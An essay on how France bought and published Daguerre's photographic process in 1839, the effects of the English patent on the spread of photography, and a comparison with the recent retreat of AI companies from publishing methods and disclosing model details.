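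Even an inferior rival process could reduce the value of Daguerre's secret. His pictures were far more detailed than anything on paper, but the paper processes were improving quickly, so he had good reason to sell in 1839 rather than wait. Neither parliamentary report took this into account when recommending the price.

Arago, who persuaded France to publish Daguerre's process, may also have helped delay publication of Bayard's competing one. In 1854 the journal *La Lumière*, drawing on Bayard's manuscript notes, reported that Arago had pressed him not to publish before 1840, so as not to damage Daguerre's prestige, and had given him a small grant along with the request. Bayard had a grievance, and the report came fifteen years later, but it is consistent with what Bayard did next. On 11 November 1839 he lodged a sealed letter describing his process with the Académie des Sciences, which did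 not open it until February 1841.

### From the vote to the disclosure

The deputies passed the bill in July and the peers soon afterwards. Distillations puts the bill's passage on or around 1 August, while the caption to Bridgeman Images' *Photography act (on Daguerre's invention), 1839 (photo)* dates the law to 7 August. On 14 August, five days before the disclosure, an agent acting for Daguerre took out a patent in England.

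The process stayed secret throughout. Perrine's summary of Arago's address of 7 January has him describing the iodine, the mercury and the salt bath, which would mean he disclosed the process seven months early. That must be a later description attached to the wrong date. In July Arago told the deputies only that the plates were copper with a thin coating of silver, and said that the rest ought to remain secret until the bill had passed. Daguerre had decided not to show his pictures again until the Chamber had voted, though he made an exception for Morse, who called on him that spring.

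On 19 August the public seats at the Institut de France were full by one o'clock for a meeting at three, and more than two hundred people waited in the courtyard. Arago began by apologising for standing in Daguerre's place. He said he had begged Daguerre that morning to speak, but Daguerre had pleaded a sore throat and the difficulty of explaining himself without diagrams. Arago then spoke without notes and, by several accounts, bewildered most of his listeners. Ludwig Pfau, a German in the crowd outside, remembered the first people to emerge shouting "Silver iodide" and "Quicksilver" to others who had no idea what they meant, which suggests that the secret had not already got out.

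Daguerre and Isidore sold the daguerreotype process to the French state after private buyers had declined it, and the state then published it. The process became public through this sale, not through theft, a leak or a rival's discovery. The failure to find private buyers helped bring the sale about. Distillations reports that Daguerre was approaching prominent scientists for subscriptions late in 1838 when Arago realised how important the process was and decided that it should not belong to a few individuals. Arago might not have become involved without the search for subscribers, but the law that followed also depended on his own conviction.

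### Was it a buyout?

Kremer modeled his proposal for patent buyouts on an account in which the French government bought Daguerre's patent in July 1839 and opened it to everyone outside England. According to that account, people all over the world then adopted and improved the process. Kremer also concluded that government patent purchases may encourage inventors to patent their discoveries rather than rely on trade secrecy.

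Khan replied that the patent never existed. She searched the nineteenth-century records and found that Daguerre had not obtained a French patent for this or any other invention. She sees the affair as rent-seeking, which means gaining money through political influence rather than by producing something people will pay for. Daguerre avoided the high patent fees and the work of finding licensees by securing a powerful patron, who lobbied for a grant. The same patron then verified the packet for the government, which Khan calls "something of a conflict of interest" in her working paper. A real patent buyout came up only in England, where Daguerre and his agent offered the English patent to the British government in March 1840. The government declined the next day.

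Khan is right about the patent, and this undermines Kremer's lesson. Inventors who read about Daguerre would learn that he kept an unpatented method secret until the state paid him for it, which would, if anything, encourage them to be secretive too. The case also doesn't support Kremer's proposal to set the price by auction, because all the bidders would have needed to know Daguerre's secret before they could value it.

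The central part of Kremer's account still holds. The French government paid inventors so that everyone in the country could use their work, so the purchase was a buyout, though of a secret. The public gained more in one respect than it would have from the purchase of a patent, because the state paid for disclosure as well as the freedom to use the process.

Khan presents the line about the invention belonging to everyone or remaining unknown as Daguerre's plea to the legislature, but it comes from Duchâtel's speech. She also says that the English patent disproves the claim that the invention could not be patented. The patent shows that English law allowed a patent on the process, but not that Daguerre could have enforced one against thousands of French amateurs.

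Her charge of lobbying is well founded. Perrine reviews several political motives that historians have suggested for Arago, including rivalry with Britain and a republican belief that the state could replace private enterprise. One suggestion, that he promoted Daguerre to limit the king's power, is harder to believe, because the king's own minister introduced the bill in the king's name. The treatment of Bayard is the best evidence that patronage mattered. He got a small grant, which one writer quoted by Perrine puts at 600 francs, while Daguerre got ten times as much every year for life. At a commemoration in 1989, the president of the Académie des Sciences asked what would have happened if Bayard had been Arago's friend.

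Despite this influence, the state received a method that worked, and the deputies could inspect the pictures before they voted. Some of what Khan objects to happens whenever someone buys a secret, because the buyer needs somebody who has seen it and can vouch for it, and the inventor will naturally confide in a supporter. A second expert who repeated the process independently would have been a better safeguard than Gay-Lussac, who had only heard it explained.

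Khan also objects that the purchase made other people's work public property without their permission or payment. The washing bath that Daguerre's manual recommends is an example. The astronomer John Herschel showed in 1839 that hyposulphite of soda removed the unaltered silver salts from a picture, and Distillations says that Daguerre adopted it at once. Herschel received no share of the pension. But Daguerre could use Herschel's method whether or not France bought the daguerreotype, which weakens the objection.

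It is harder to tell whether the price was right. Khan doubts that 10,000 francs a year reflected the invention's value, given the substitutes already emerging, and nobody in parliament seems to have tried to calculate that value. The purchase alone also does not show how much free release contributed to the spread of photography. Kremer thinks free use plausibly led more people to take up the process, but concedes that he has no evidence of what would have happened without it.

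## What followed the release: free use abroad, licences in England

England provides something close to the comparison that Kremer lacked, because photographers there could read the same instructions as everyone else but needed a licence to use them. Daguerre's agent had patented the process in England, and the licence requirement lasted for the next fourteen years. In most other countries, people could use the process for free.

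### From Paris to New York

Publishers issued about thirty editions of Daguerre's manual, in several languages, by the end of 1840. Daguerre and Isidore kept earning from the process after its release because the Paris firm of Alphonse Giroux sold the official apparatus and shared the profits with them. National Museums Scotland's *Inventors of photography* describes the enthusiasm in France as "daguerreotypomania".

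Americans first read about the daguerreotype on 20 April 1839, when a New York newspaper printed Morse's letter about his visit to Daguerre. According to Perich's *New or Improved?* (2021), a study of early American photographic patents, some began experimenting before any instructions arrived. Morse had brought a lens home from France and hired a cabinet maker to build a camera around it, because nobody in the country made cameras yet. But the first successful American daguerreotype dates from September 1839, after Arago's disclosure, according to Spartacus Educational's *The History of Photography in Brighton*. The same source says that Alexander Wolcott and John Johnson opened the world's first daguerreotype portrait studio in New York at the beginning of March 1840, less than seven months after the disclosure.

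François Gouraud, an agent for Giroux, reached New York in November 1839 with a collection of daguerreotypes. He exhibited them, lectured and gave paid lessons, then did the same in Boston the following spring. Americans were already making daguerreotypes when he arrived, so he was mainly selling good examples and practical teaching.

The process reached England just as quickly, despite the patent. The chemist George Shaw reputedly made a daguerreotype in Birmingham within two days of the announcement (Gane, 2023, *Photography and electroplate in 1840s Birmingham*). This is hard to believe, because news from Paris took about that long to reach London. On 24 October a Frenchman called Ste Croix demonstrated the process to Birmingham's scientific men, then spent four days giving lectures and private lessons to a wider audience that included metal manufacturers.

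### Learning from the manual

Duchâtel had told the deputies that once the process was known, the clumsiest beginner would match an accomplished artist. He was right that the operator did not need to know how to draw. People who had never met Daguerre were soon making pictures by his method, whereas Isidore could not reproduce his father's process. But the early successes came from people with useful skills or equipment rather than from clumsy beginners. Morse was a painter and inventor, Shaw was a chemist, and Wolcott already had telescope mirrors, according to a period handbook reproduced by Grande Arte.

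Some early failures had more to do with the materials than with the operator's technique. Gane cites research by Mike Robinson, a modern practitioner of the process, on early demonstrations that used plates from the London chemist John Thomas Cooper. Impurities in the silver made the pictures flat, grey and indistinct. The metallurgist Hugh Lee Pattinson had the same trouble. A beginner who got a grey picture could easily have blamed the polishing or the iodine and repeated both steps more carefully without improving the result.

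Gane also tested the plates herself, with a specialist in historic photography. On a traditional plate, heat and rollers bond a sheet of silver to the base metal. She compared three of these with three plates of the same size that she had electroplated, using an electric current to deposit the silver. The electroplated silver was easier to polish and gave faster, more consistent exposures. The trial was small, but its result agrees with the recollections of two photographers from the daguerreotype period, who said in 1890 that electroplated plates gave better pictures.

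Learners still wanted a teacher even when they could buy a manual. In 1843 Benjamin Marrian, a Birmingham brass founder, asked Talbot to show him the calotype in person, as "the shortest and surest method of arriving at perfection in the manipulation". Even ten years later, experienced photographers differed over technique. In 1853 a journalist for Charles Dickens's magazine *Household Words* (available on Dickens Journals Online) found that the London photographer J. J. E. Mayall sometimes made his plates less sensitive to suit the weather. His rival Antoine Claudet always made his as sensitive as possible and relied on his dexterity when the sun was strong.

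So a capable person with good silver could get started with the manual alone, then learn the rest through practice or from a teacher. Duchâtel had promised more than that. Still, people could learn the remaining skills in weeks or months, and could then make a living by selling portraits or lessons.

### Shorter exposures

Daguerre had promised to publish any improvements of his own, but other people made the important ones, most of them within two years.

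Wolcott got more light onto the plate by replacing the camera's lens with a concave mirror eight inches across. The plate measured only two inches by two and a half. He patented the camera in the United States on 8 May 1840. That year the mathematician Joseph Petzval, in Vienna, designed a portrait lens that admitted roughly sixteen times as much light as Daguerre's. It worked with larger plates than Wolcott's mirror could cover, and opticians in other countries soon copied it.

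Others made the plate itself more sensitive. John Frederick Goddard, a science lecturer employed by the English businessman Richard Beard, added bromine to the iodine. This cut exposures to less than a minute, or to a few seconds in bright sunshine, according to Spartacus Educational's *Richard Beard and the Daguerreotype Patent in England*. That account dates the mixture to early 1841, but *Richard Beard (photographer)* cites a notice of a "valuable improvement" that Goddard published on 12 December 1840.

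Claudet, a French glass merchant living in London, developed his own accelerator in 1841, using compounds of chlorine and bromine. He gave it to all photographers by announcing it through the Royal Society and the Académie des Sciences. He told *Household Words* that a portrait on a plate prepared only with iodine had taken five minutes, not the twenty-five stated by the jurors of the Great Exhibition. With his coating, a portrait took between a second and a minute, depending on the light.

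The French physicist Hippolyte Fizeau published a method of gold toning in 1840. The operator warmed a gold solution on the finished plate, which strengthened the picture's contrast and made it harder to rub off. In England, however, Beard bought a patent on gilding photographs in 1841 from Elkington, a Birmingham electroplating firm.

Birmingham's metal trades also improved the plates, largely by accident. Around 1843 Shaw photographed the silversmith Francis Marrian, Benjamin's brother, pouring milk into a cup. Gane estimates from the sharp shape of the falling milk that the exposure lasted less than two seconds. She attributes some of this speed to the use of a magneto, a generator patented by John Stephen Woolrich in 1842, to electroplate the plates. Its slow, steady current deposited a soft, coarse-grained silver that was poor for tableware but very good for photography.

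Inventors published much of the new chemistry and patented much of the new equipment, with exceptions to both patterns. American dealers, for example, sold bromine mixtures known as "quickstuff" and often kept the recipes secret. Perich finds no more than six American photographic patents in any year from 1840 to 1854, and she thinks the count understates how much photographers were inventing. *Household Words* praised photographers for throwing their discoveries "into the common heap".

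However, Goddard and Claudet both worked in London, where the patent applied. Beard had already patented Wolcott's camera in England when he employed Goddard. He meant to sell portraits, so he stood to gain from shorter exposures. His investment suggests that a private owner could have good reason to improve the process, at least once others could read how it worked, although Gay-Lussac had warned the peers that it would stagnate in private hands.

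### The English patent

The patent agent Miles Berry obtained the English patent on 14 August 1839 on behalf of Daguerre and Isidore, according to *Protecting and Exploiting Photography Through Intellectual Property in the Long Nineteenth-Century Britain* (Pritchard, 2020). English law let an agent patent an invention for a foreigner. The timing mattered because an invention had to be new in England, and newspapers there would print the secret soon after Arago revealed it five days later. Khan accuses Daguerre of breaking a bargain to free the process for the entire world. Arago and Duchâtel had described the purchase in those terms, although a French law could not by itself decide who might use the process in England.

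Daguerre and Berry had trouble selling licences. On 30 March 1840 they asked the British government to buy the patent and open it to the public, saying they had to ask "so large a sum to Individuals for Licences that few can afford" one. This was a weak reason for a subsidy, since they had set the price themselves. But their statement is good evidence that the fee was keeping people out, because they were the ones collecting it. The Treasury declined the next day. Unlike the French deputies, its officials could have read the whole process before deciding, so the difficulty of judging a secret before buying it does not explain their refusal.

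Beard, a coal merchant who speculated in patents, saw more value in it. He opened England's first photographic portrait studio on 23 March 1841, at the Royal Polytechnic Institution in London, and bought the patent rights that summer. According to the newsletter Wavefront (1987), he paid £800 for them and made between £25,000 and £35,000 in 1842. Those earnings look much too high. At a guinea a portrait, even £25,000 would have required nearly 24,000 sittings in a year, unless much of it came from licence fees. Edwards estimates in *Making a Case* that only tens of thousands of daguerreotypes were made in Britain over the whole period.

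Beard's patent covered England, Wales, Berwick-upon-Tweed and the colonies. He never acquired the separate patents required for Scotland and Ireland, so anyone could open a studio there without his permission. Where his patent applied, he sold licences for particular towns or districts, sometimes took a royalty on each portrait, and could supply the apparatus. A licence cost around £200, about six years' wages for a semi-skilled worker, according to *Women in Photography 1840-1900* (Jay, 1982). Fifteen licensed studios were already operating in 1842.

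Claudet avoided Beard's terms because he had bought a licence directly from Daguerre. Beard sued him and lost on a technicality. Claudet's licence still limited him to three complete sets of apparatus, and he never ran more than two studios at once.

*Household Words* reported that Beard had tried to enforce his rights only once, but Edwards counts six legal cases during the 1840s and says Beard won all but the one against Claudet. Two were against his own licensees, Alfred Barber of Nottingham and Edward Holland of York, who had fallen behind with their payments. In January 1843 Beard's lawyers asked the court to stop Barber from using the process or passing on his licence, as a report in Luminous-Lint's *Law Reports of Patent Cases* shows. Other defendants, in London and Truro, had set up without permission.

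Beard's longest case, from 1845 to 1849, was against the dealer Jeremiah Egerton, who gave lessons and sold materials such as iodine, distilled water and silver plates. Beard argued that this infringed his patent too, and he also tried to stop Egerton from publishing a translation of a French manual. He was trying to control who could teach an invention that the law required a patentee to publish.

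How many people Beard deterred is hard to know. Edwards describes would-be photographers who moved to Scotland, the Channel Islands, the United States or Brazil to get away from the patent. A portraitist in Sussex carefully avoided the word "daguerreotype" in describing his work. Sussex PhotoHistory's *An Outline History of Professional Photography in Sussex from 1841 to 1855* suggests that this was probably for fear of Beard. Gane thinks that the Marrian brothers wanted to open a studio using Woolrich's plates. In 1843 Benjamin Marrian asked Talbot for the exclusive right to use the calotype in Birmingham, where Beard had already licensed someone else for the daguerreotype. But Talbot's process used paper, which made the brothers' skill with metal useless, and no studio seems to have followed. Much of this is Gane's reconstruction, since the letters do not set out a plan to use Woolrich's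 plates.

Popular accounts, including Wavefront, say that the litigation bankrupted Beard. Edwards disputes this. Beard was declared bankrupt in October 1849, but he had settled with his creditors by June 1850. Photographers in several towns still advertised licences from him over the next few years, and his monopoly probably lasted until the patent expired on 14 August 1853.

### The calotype and collodion

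Talbot patented the calotype in England in 1841. Light left a faint or invisible image on his sensitised paper, and a chemical wash brought it out as a negative, in which light and dark are reversed. The photographer could then print any number of positive pictures from it. A daguerreotype, however, was a single metal plate, so a customer who wanted a second one had to sit again or have the first photographed.

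This was a considerable advantage, but it did not make the patent lucrative. Talbot's first licensee, Henry Collen, agreed to pay him 30% of his takings. Pritchard reports that Talbot's share came to no more than £200 over three years, so Collen cannot have taken much more than £650.

In the United States the calotype had to compete with the daguerreotype, which was free to use. Edward Anthony, a leading dealer in photographic supplies, spent nearly a year trying to buy the American rights to the calotype, but Talbot turned him down. In May 1849 Talbot sold them for £1,000 to William and Frederick Langenheim, who ran a successful daguerreotype studio in Philadelphia. The brothers needed to sell about sixty licences to cover their payments. They had sold none by September, and they had dissolved their business by the end of 1851.

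Perich mentions other reasons for the failure, including a cholera epidemic and the aftermath of the war with Mexico. Calotypes were also less detailed than daguerreotypes. But she gives most weight to the historian David Hanlon's explanation that studio owners would not pay to use an unproven process while the public was happy with one that had no patent restrictions.

Frederick Scott Archer published the collodion process in 1851 without patenting it. The photographer coated a sheet of glass with collodion, a sticky solution of guncotton in ether, made it sensitive to light with silver nitrate and exposed it while it was still wet. This produced a glass negative that had much of the daguerreotype's detail and, like the calotype, could be used to make copies. The method was messy, and the photographer had to work quickly, but it largely replaced both older processes during the 1850s. Luminous-Lint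 attributes how quickly it overtook the daguerreotype to this ability to make copies.

Talbot nearly prevented this in England. In 1852 he gave up his patent rights except over commercial portraits, which most professionals wanted to sell. He also claimed that collodion infringed his calotype patent, and used this claim to close several studios. Silvester Laroche, a London photographer, fought him in court. In December 1854 the jury recognised Talbot as the inventor of the calotype but found that Laroche had not infringed the patent by using collodion. The daguerreotype patent had already expired, so English photographers could now use any of the main processes freely, though they still needed Talbot's permission to sell calotype portraits.

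### Counting photographers

Jay compared the number of people who gave photography as their occupation in the census of England and Wales with the number in the United States census, taken a year earlier. The rates below are his totals divided by the census populations.

| Census | England and Wales | Per million people | United States | Per million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1850–51 | 51 | 3 | nearly 700 | 30 |
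| 1860–61 | 2,957 | 147 | 2,623 | 83 |

When licences were compulsory, the United States had about ten times as many photographers per person as England and Wales. Ten years later, when the patents no longer restricted photographers, England and Wales had more per person than the United States. Jay concludes that the patents had held back English photography, which "instantly boomed" after Laroche's victory.

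The figure of 51 is almost certainly too low. Edwards writes of hundreds of studios making daguerreotypes in Beard's territory over the life of the process, and it is hard to see how so few people could have run them, even allowing for studios that soon closed. Jay warns that a photographer who was also a dentist or a blacksmith might appear under the other trade. American officials had difficulties too, listing only daguerreotypists in 1850 and using separate categories for daguerreotypists and photographers in 1860.

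Even a large error would not remove the difference in growth, though. If England and Wales had 300 photographers in 1851, their number still grew about tenfold in the next decade, while the American number grew 3.8 times. But the 1851 gap between the two in photographers per head would shrink from tenfold to less than twofold, so the evidence for a late English boom is stronger than the evidence for a severe shortage before it.

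The boom also had more than one cause. Collodion arrived in the same decade as the end of the patents, and cheap paper prints would have attracted new customers under any law. Americans took up collodion too, but their growth is only a rough guide to what the new technology could do without a big change in the law, because incomes, fashions and the cost of opening a studio differed between the two countries. England also had two patentees, Beard and Talbot, and their effects cannot be separated using the census totals.

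There seems to be no comparable count for France, which is a serious gap because the French state paid for the release. Scotland would be an even better test, because its people were much like England's in wealth and taste but neither Beard's patent nor Talbot's applied there. Jay's figures don't cover Scotland.

### Kremer and Khan on the spread of photography

The English evidence supports Kremer's claim that free use sped adoption. Daguerre and Berry admitted that few people could afford a licence, Beard shut down some who worked without one, and the number of photographers rose steeply after the restrictions ended. This evidence does not give a reliable estimate of the effect's size. It also does not show what would have happened if Daguerre had kept his secret, because both countries had the instructions. Premise 3 of the argument from precedent is that publication made the method spread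 and improve. In England, publication was enough for people to improve the process, but the licence fee still limited how many could use it.

Khan agrees that the daguerreotype spread quickly and counts this as an advantage of the French policy. But she objects that the daguerreotype was short-lived, while Talbot's method of printing from negatives prevailed until digital photography. In her view, France paid for a process that photographers would abandon within about twenty years.

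Khan is right that the negative outlasted the daguerreotype, but a patented process did not make it dominant. Talbot's calotype earned him little from his first licensee and failed commercially in the United States. Photographers adopted negatives in large numbers only when Archer offered a negative process without a fee, which also supports Kremer's point about free use. Khan's objection does help identify a possible drawback of the purchase. The Langenheims could not sell calotype licences partly because the daguerreotype was free, so the purchase may have delayed the American move to negatives by a few years.

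Collodion also shows that a process could spread without a buyout. No government paid Archer for it, and he died poor in 1857.

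## What machine learning publishes and what AI companies now hold back

Machine learning researchers build programs that learn from examples. For years their employers let them give their methods away, as Archer had done with collodion. In 2017 a team at Google published the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it.

### Why researchers published

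Machine learning researchers usually post new results as preprints, papers that go online before other scientists have reviewed them. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) point out in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* that AI preprints often appear months or years before the reviewed version. A preprint also establishes who was first, but its author gets no credit until other people can read it, whereas Bayard's sealed letter could establish that he was first while keeping his process hidden.

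The reviewed version normally appears at a conference. The five leading AI conferences published 12,026 papers in 2024, ten times as many as in 2014. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to check 56,800 papers from these conferences for things another team would need to repeat the work, such as code, data and experimental settings. Among papers reporting experiments, the share with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024, and the share with neither fell from 29% to 4%.

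Formal rules explain little of this change. The NeurIPS conference introduced the first reproducibility checklist for authors in 2019, and three of the other conferences followed between 2021 and 2023. But the share of papers with open code was already rising by about four percentage points a year before 2019, and by nearly six a year afterwards. The checklists may have had more effect on details that authors leave out unless asked. At NeurIPS, the share of papers describing the hardware grew by less than one percentage point a year before the checklist and by almost twelve a year after it.

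Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of papers whose results other people could reproduce rose from 28% to 64%. This estimate is much less reliable, because it relies on success rates from attempts to reproduce just 22 papers. Those attempts succeeded for six of the seven papers with code and data, and for five of the fifteen with data alone.

Benchmarks encourage openness too. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method, used to compare systems. Other researchers are more likely to believe a claimed record score if they can run the code themselves.

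Publishing also helps researchers get better jobs, because other people can read and cite their work, and a secret result is hard to put on a CV. Semafor reports that for a decade big technology companies lured academics with higher pay and the promise that they could go on publishing. *Who is leading in AI?*, a study of 25 companies' research up to June 2023, found that only 3.6% of the publications came from more than one of these companies. Apart from hiring each other's staff, the companies presumably learned about each other's work mainly by reading published papers.

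Niépce and Daguerre had no such constraint, since neither needed readers to earn a living. The Académie even let Arago praise Daguerre's pictures without explaining the method.

Machine learning's norms, though, apply only to people who want to publish. A conference can ask its authors for code, but it can't ask a company for a paper it doesn't want to publish, and Coakley and colleagues' figures leave out research that companies never submit. Published AI research can therefore become more open every year while the methods behind the best models are increasingly kept secret.

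### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI, then a nonprofit, predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing.

OpenAI acted on this in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text. It published a paper about the model and released a small version, but held back the full version, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then, two graduate students from Brown University had trained and released a copy of the same size.

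Fear of misuse is a believable motive here, though some critics suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the whole model within nine months, which would be odd if it had hoped to sell it. The students' copy also suggests that capable people could work from the published paper and whatever else was public, so OpenAI had withheld a finished model more than a method.

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights private and sold access to the model, but its paper gave the model's size and a breakdown of the training data. OpenAI withheld both from the *GPT-4 Technical Report* in March 2023, along with further details of the data, architecture, hardware, training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) and training method. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

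Fortune (2023) quoted a critic's complaint that the 98-page paper disclosed nothing about the contents of the training set, which was only a slight exaggeration. OpenAI said it had used public data, such as text from the internet, and data licensed from other companies, and had adjusted the model using human feedback. A rival could learn little from this about how to build the model, just as someone who knew only that a daguerreotype was silver on copper would know little about how to make one.

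The paper gave both competition and safety as reasons for the secrecy, without ranking them. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune that the secrecy was primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment" and OpenAI did not want rivals to replicate its work quickly. He said safety would become an important reason later, as models became capable of serious harm.

OpenAI also planned to share more technical details with outsiders who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. Daguerre had similarly confided in Arago, but Arago was working towards publication.

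Semafor reports that after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the top AI firms began asking employees to keep their accomplishments secret and in some cases to stop publishing papers. In 2024 OpenAI also began hiding from users most of the reasoning that its o1 model wrote out before answering.

### Google DeepMind's embargo

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, had a long tradition of open research. On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the laboratory had tightened its publication rules, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

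Under the new rules, researchers had to wait six months before releasing "strategic" papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. They often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a current researcher who could not imagine the laboratory releasing the transformer papers now. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that some papers, such as those with sensitive information about Google's Gemini models, could not be published at all.

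The limits were meant to keep a commercial edge over competitors, according to the summary in *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). All these articles rely on the same newspaper report and its unnamed sources, so the general move toward publishing less is better established than the details.

Six months is a long delay in AI, though short by patent standards. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that models with open weights trail the best closed ones by about four months on average. If competitors can match a whole model in four months, a method withheld for six may have lost much of its commercial value by the time it is published. The comparison is rough, since competitors may catch up by a different method and the embargoed paper could still be worth reading.

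Google was also slow to publish information about safety testing. At an international summit in 2024, it had promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and its assessments of their risks. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes how a company built and tested a model. A simplified six-page card followed three weeks later, and British lawmakers accused the company of a breach of trust, as Fortune (2025) reported. A model card gives rivals little to copy, so the delay more likely came from a rush to compete than from a wish to protect secrets, as with the embargo.

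### How many AI start-ups publish

In July 2026, John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies how science works, posted a preprint with colleagues on how much the most valuable AI start-ups contribute to the scientific literature. Celina Zhao's report for *Science*, reprinted on the blog Roughly Daily, describes their method.

The team identified 317 AI "unicorns", private companies valued at more than $1 billion, that existed between 1998 and 2025. It then searched for journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints with a company researcher as first or last author, which it took as a sign that the company had contributed substantially. It found 2,077 papers, a third of them preprints.

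More than half of the 317 companies had never led a paper. Together, all 317 accounted for about one in every thousand AI papers published in 2025. The top 5%, roughly sixteen companies, received over 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. Only eight researchers at OpenAI, which employs about 4,500 people, had written five or more of the papers counted.

The fact that half the unicorns published nothing does not establish that AI companies are publishing less than they used to. Many AI start-ups build products on other companies' models and may have no new method to hide. Low output from most companies is also not new. In *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023), which covered companies that had published at least some AI research, the median for the 160 outside the leading group was two papers, and a few companies were already doing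 most of the publishing.

Ioannidis and his colleagues also left out Google, Meta and Microsoft, because they are not start-ups. Google is a big omission, since its researchers wrote nearly one in seven of the industry's AI papers, according to *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*. Ioannidis's study also excluded blog posts and technical reports on companies' own websites, where many companies now announce their work, and counted papers only if company staff were first or last author.

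Counting papers can also make a company look more open than it is. The GPT-4 report is a long, freely available scientific document, but it omits the training method.

The study found that Chinese companies consistently published more papers than American ones. The leading Chinese developers also tend to release their models' weights.

### What developers disclose about their models

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure more directly. Foundation models are large general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots. For the third and latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked 100 yes-or-no questions about each of 13 companies. Two people scored every answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores.

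The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14. The table shows the percentage of questions that selected companies satisfied in five of the areas covered.

| Company | Acquiring data | Properties of data | Compute | Risks | Safety measures in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 80 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 80 |
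| Google | 33 | 0 | 11 | 20 | 40 |
| Meta | 33 | 20 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 17 | 20 | 44 | 20 | 20 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| IBM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Average of all 13 | 31 | 15 | 26 | 32 | 37 |

Companies were most secretive about training data. Eight of the 13 disclosed nothing about its size, its mix of languages and subjects, or how an outsider could obtain it or assemble an equivalent. Companies were more open about the general training process. Roughly half described the stages of training and the purpose of each, fewer than in earlier editions. Only IBM released code that would let others train and run its model.

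OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed almost nothing about data or compute but a good deal about safety measures. Eight companies listed the measures they had built into their models after the initial training. Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI also published evidence of how well their measures worked, but no company released the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat the evaluation. Another developer could learn what kinds of protection its rivals use from these disclosures, but would often have to work out for itself how to build them and how well they work.

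AI companies now disclose less, but they still publish benchmark scores, in a form that is harder to check. Twelve of the 13 companies published results for their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released what outsiders would need to reproduce them. None reported how much the test questions overlapped with the training data, and a model trained on the questions may get an inflated score. Wan and colleagues note that good scores help to sell AI products, which would explain why companies still publish scores without the means to check them.

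The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. The drop is nearly useless as a measure of growing secrecy because 55 of the 100 questions were new, only nine stayed the same, and the standard for several others rose. A more reliable sign of a retreat is that only seven companies agreed to submit a report in 2025, down from 14 the year before, although the team approached 23 companies instead of 19. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, also disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

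Open weights do not guarantee an open method either. Among companies that release their weights, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 on the Index, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), the share of open-model downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from over 79% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in 2026 and found that none included the information about data that the Open Source Initiative requires to call a model open source.

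However, Mozilla also describes a national model that a public consortium in Switzerland trained on public supercomputers and released with its data and training code. Public institutions made the disclosure possible, as in France in 1839, although the Swiss paid for the work itself rather than buying a secret.

### The companies' reasons and the critics' replies

A drug company can publish a discovery and still profit from it because a patent protects the drug. AI companies, by contrast, have learned that they often gain little by disclosing a technical advance, the AI researcher Nur Ahmed told *Science* in the article that Roughly Daily reprinted. Google patented parts of the transformer, for example, but Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, doubts that anybody pays for it. Daguerre would have had a similar problem with a French patent.

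Abdalla says it is not a company's job to advance science. In reply, Ioannidis asks how anyone can judge whether a company's large claims for its technology are "real, validated, and reproducible" if it publishes nothing. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, doesn't mind whether companies use journals or blogs, provided they release enough code, data or weights for others to check the work and build on it.

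These replies give good reasons for wanting disclosure, but each developer still benefits when others publish and loses when it publishes its own work. The head of Iris.ai, a European start-up, warned that DeepMind's restrictions would stifle innovation, according to The Next Web. That may be true, though a small company that can read Google's research for free would want Google to keep publishing.

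IBM's score of 95 is a better argument, since it shows that a business can disclose nearly everything and stay in business. But IBM probably had less to lose. It sells mainly to other businesses and estimated that its model cost $10 million in total, a small fraction of what a leading system costs.

Fear of lawsuits is another reason for secrecy. Several developers face copyright lawsuits over their training data, and Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. A company that names its sources may help others sue it, and Wan and colleagues think this discourages disclosure. They also suggest that reporting a model's risks could expose a company to claims from people the model later harms. Daguerre had no such worry about disclosing his use of iodine and mercury. If a government offered to buy a training method today, the developer might refuse even a generous price unless it also got protection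 from lawsuits.

Safety is a good reason to withhold some information, such as instructions that would help people get round a model's safeguards. It is a poor reason to withhold which languages a model learned from or how much electricity its training used, because knowing these things is unlikely to help a terrorist. Eight of the 13 companies in the Index even described how they protect their weights from theft, a subject on which secrecy might seem essential. They included Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

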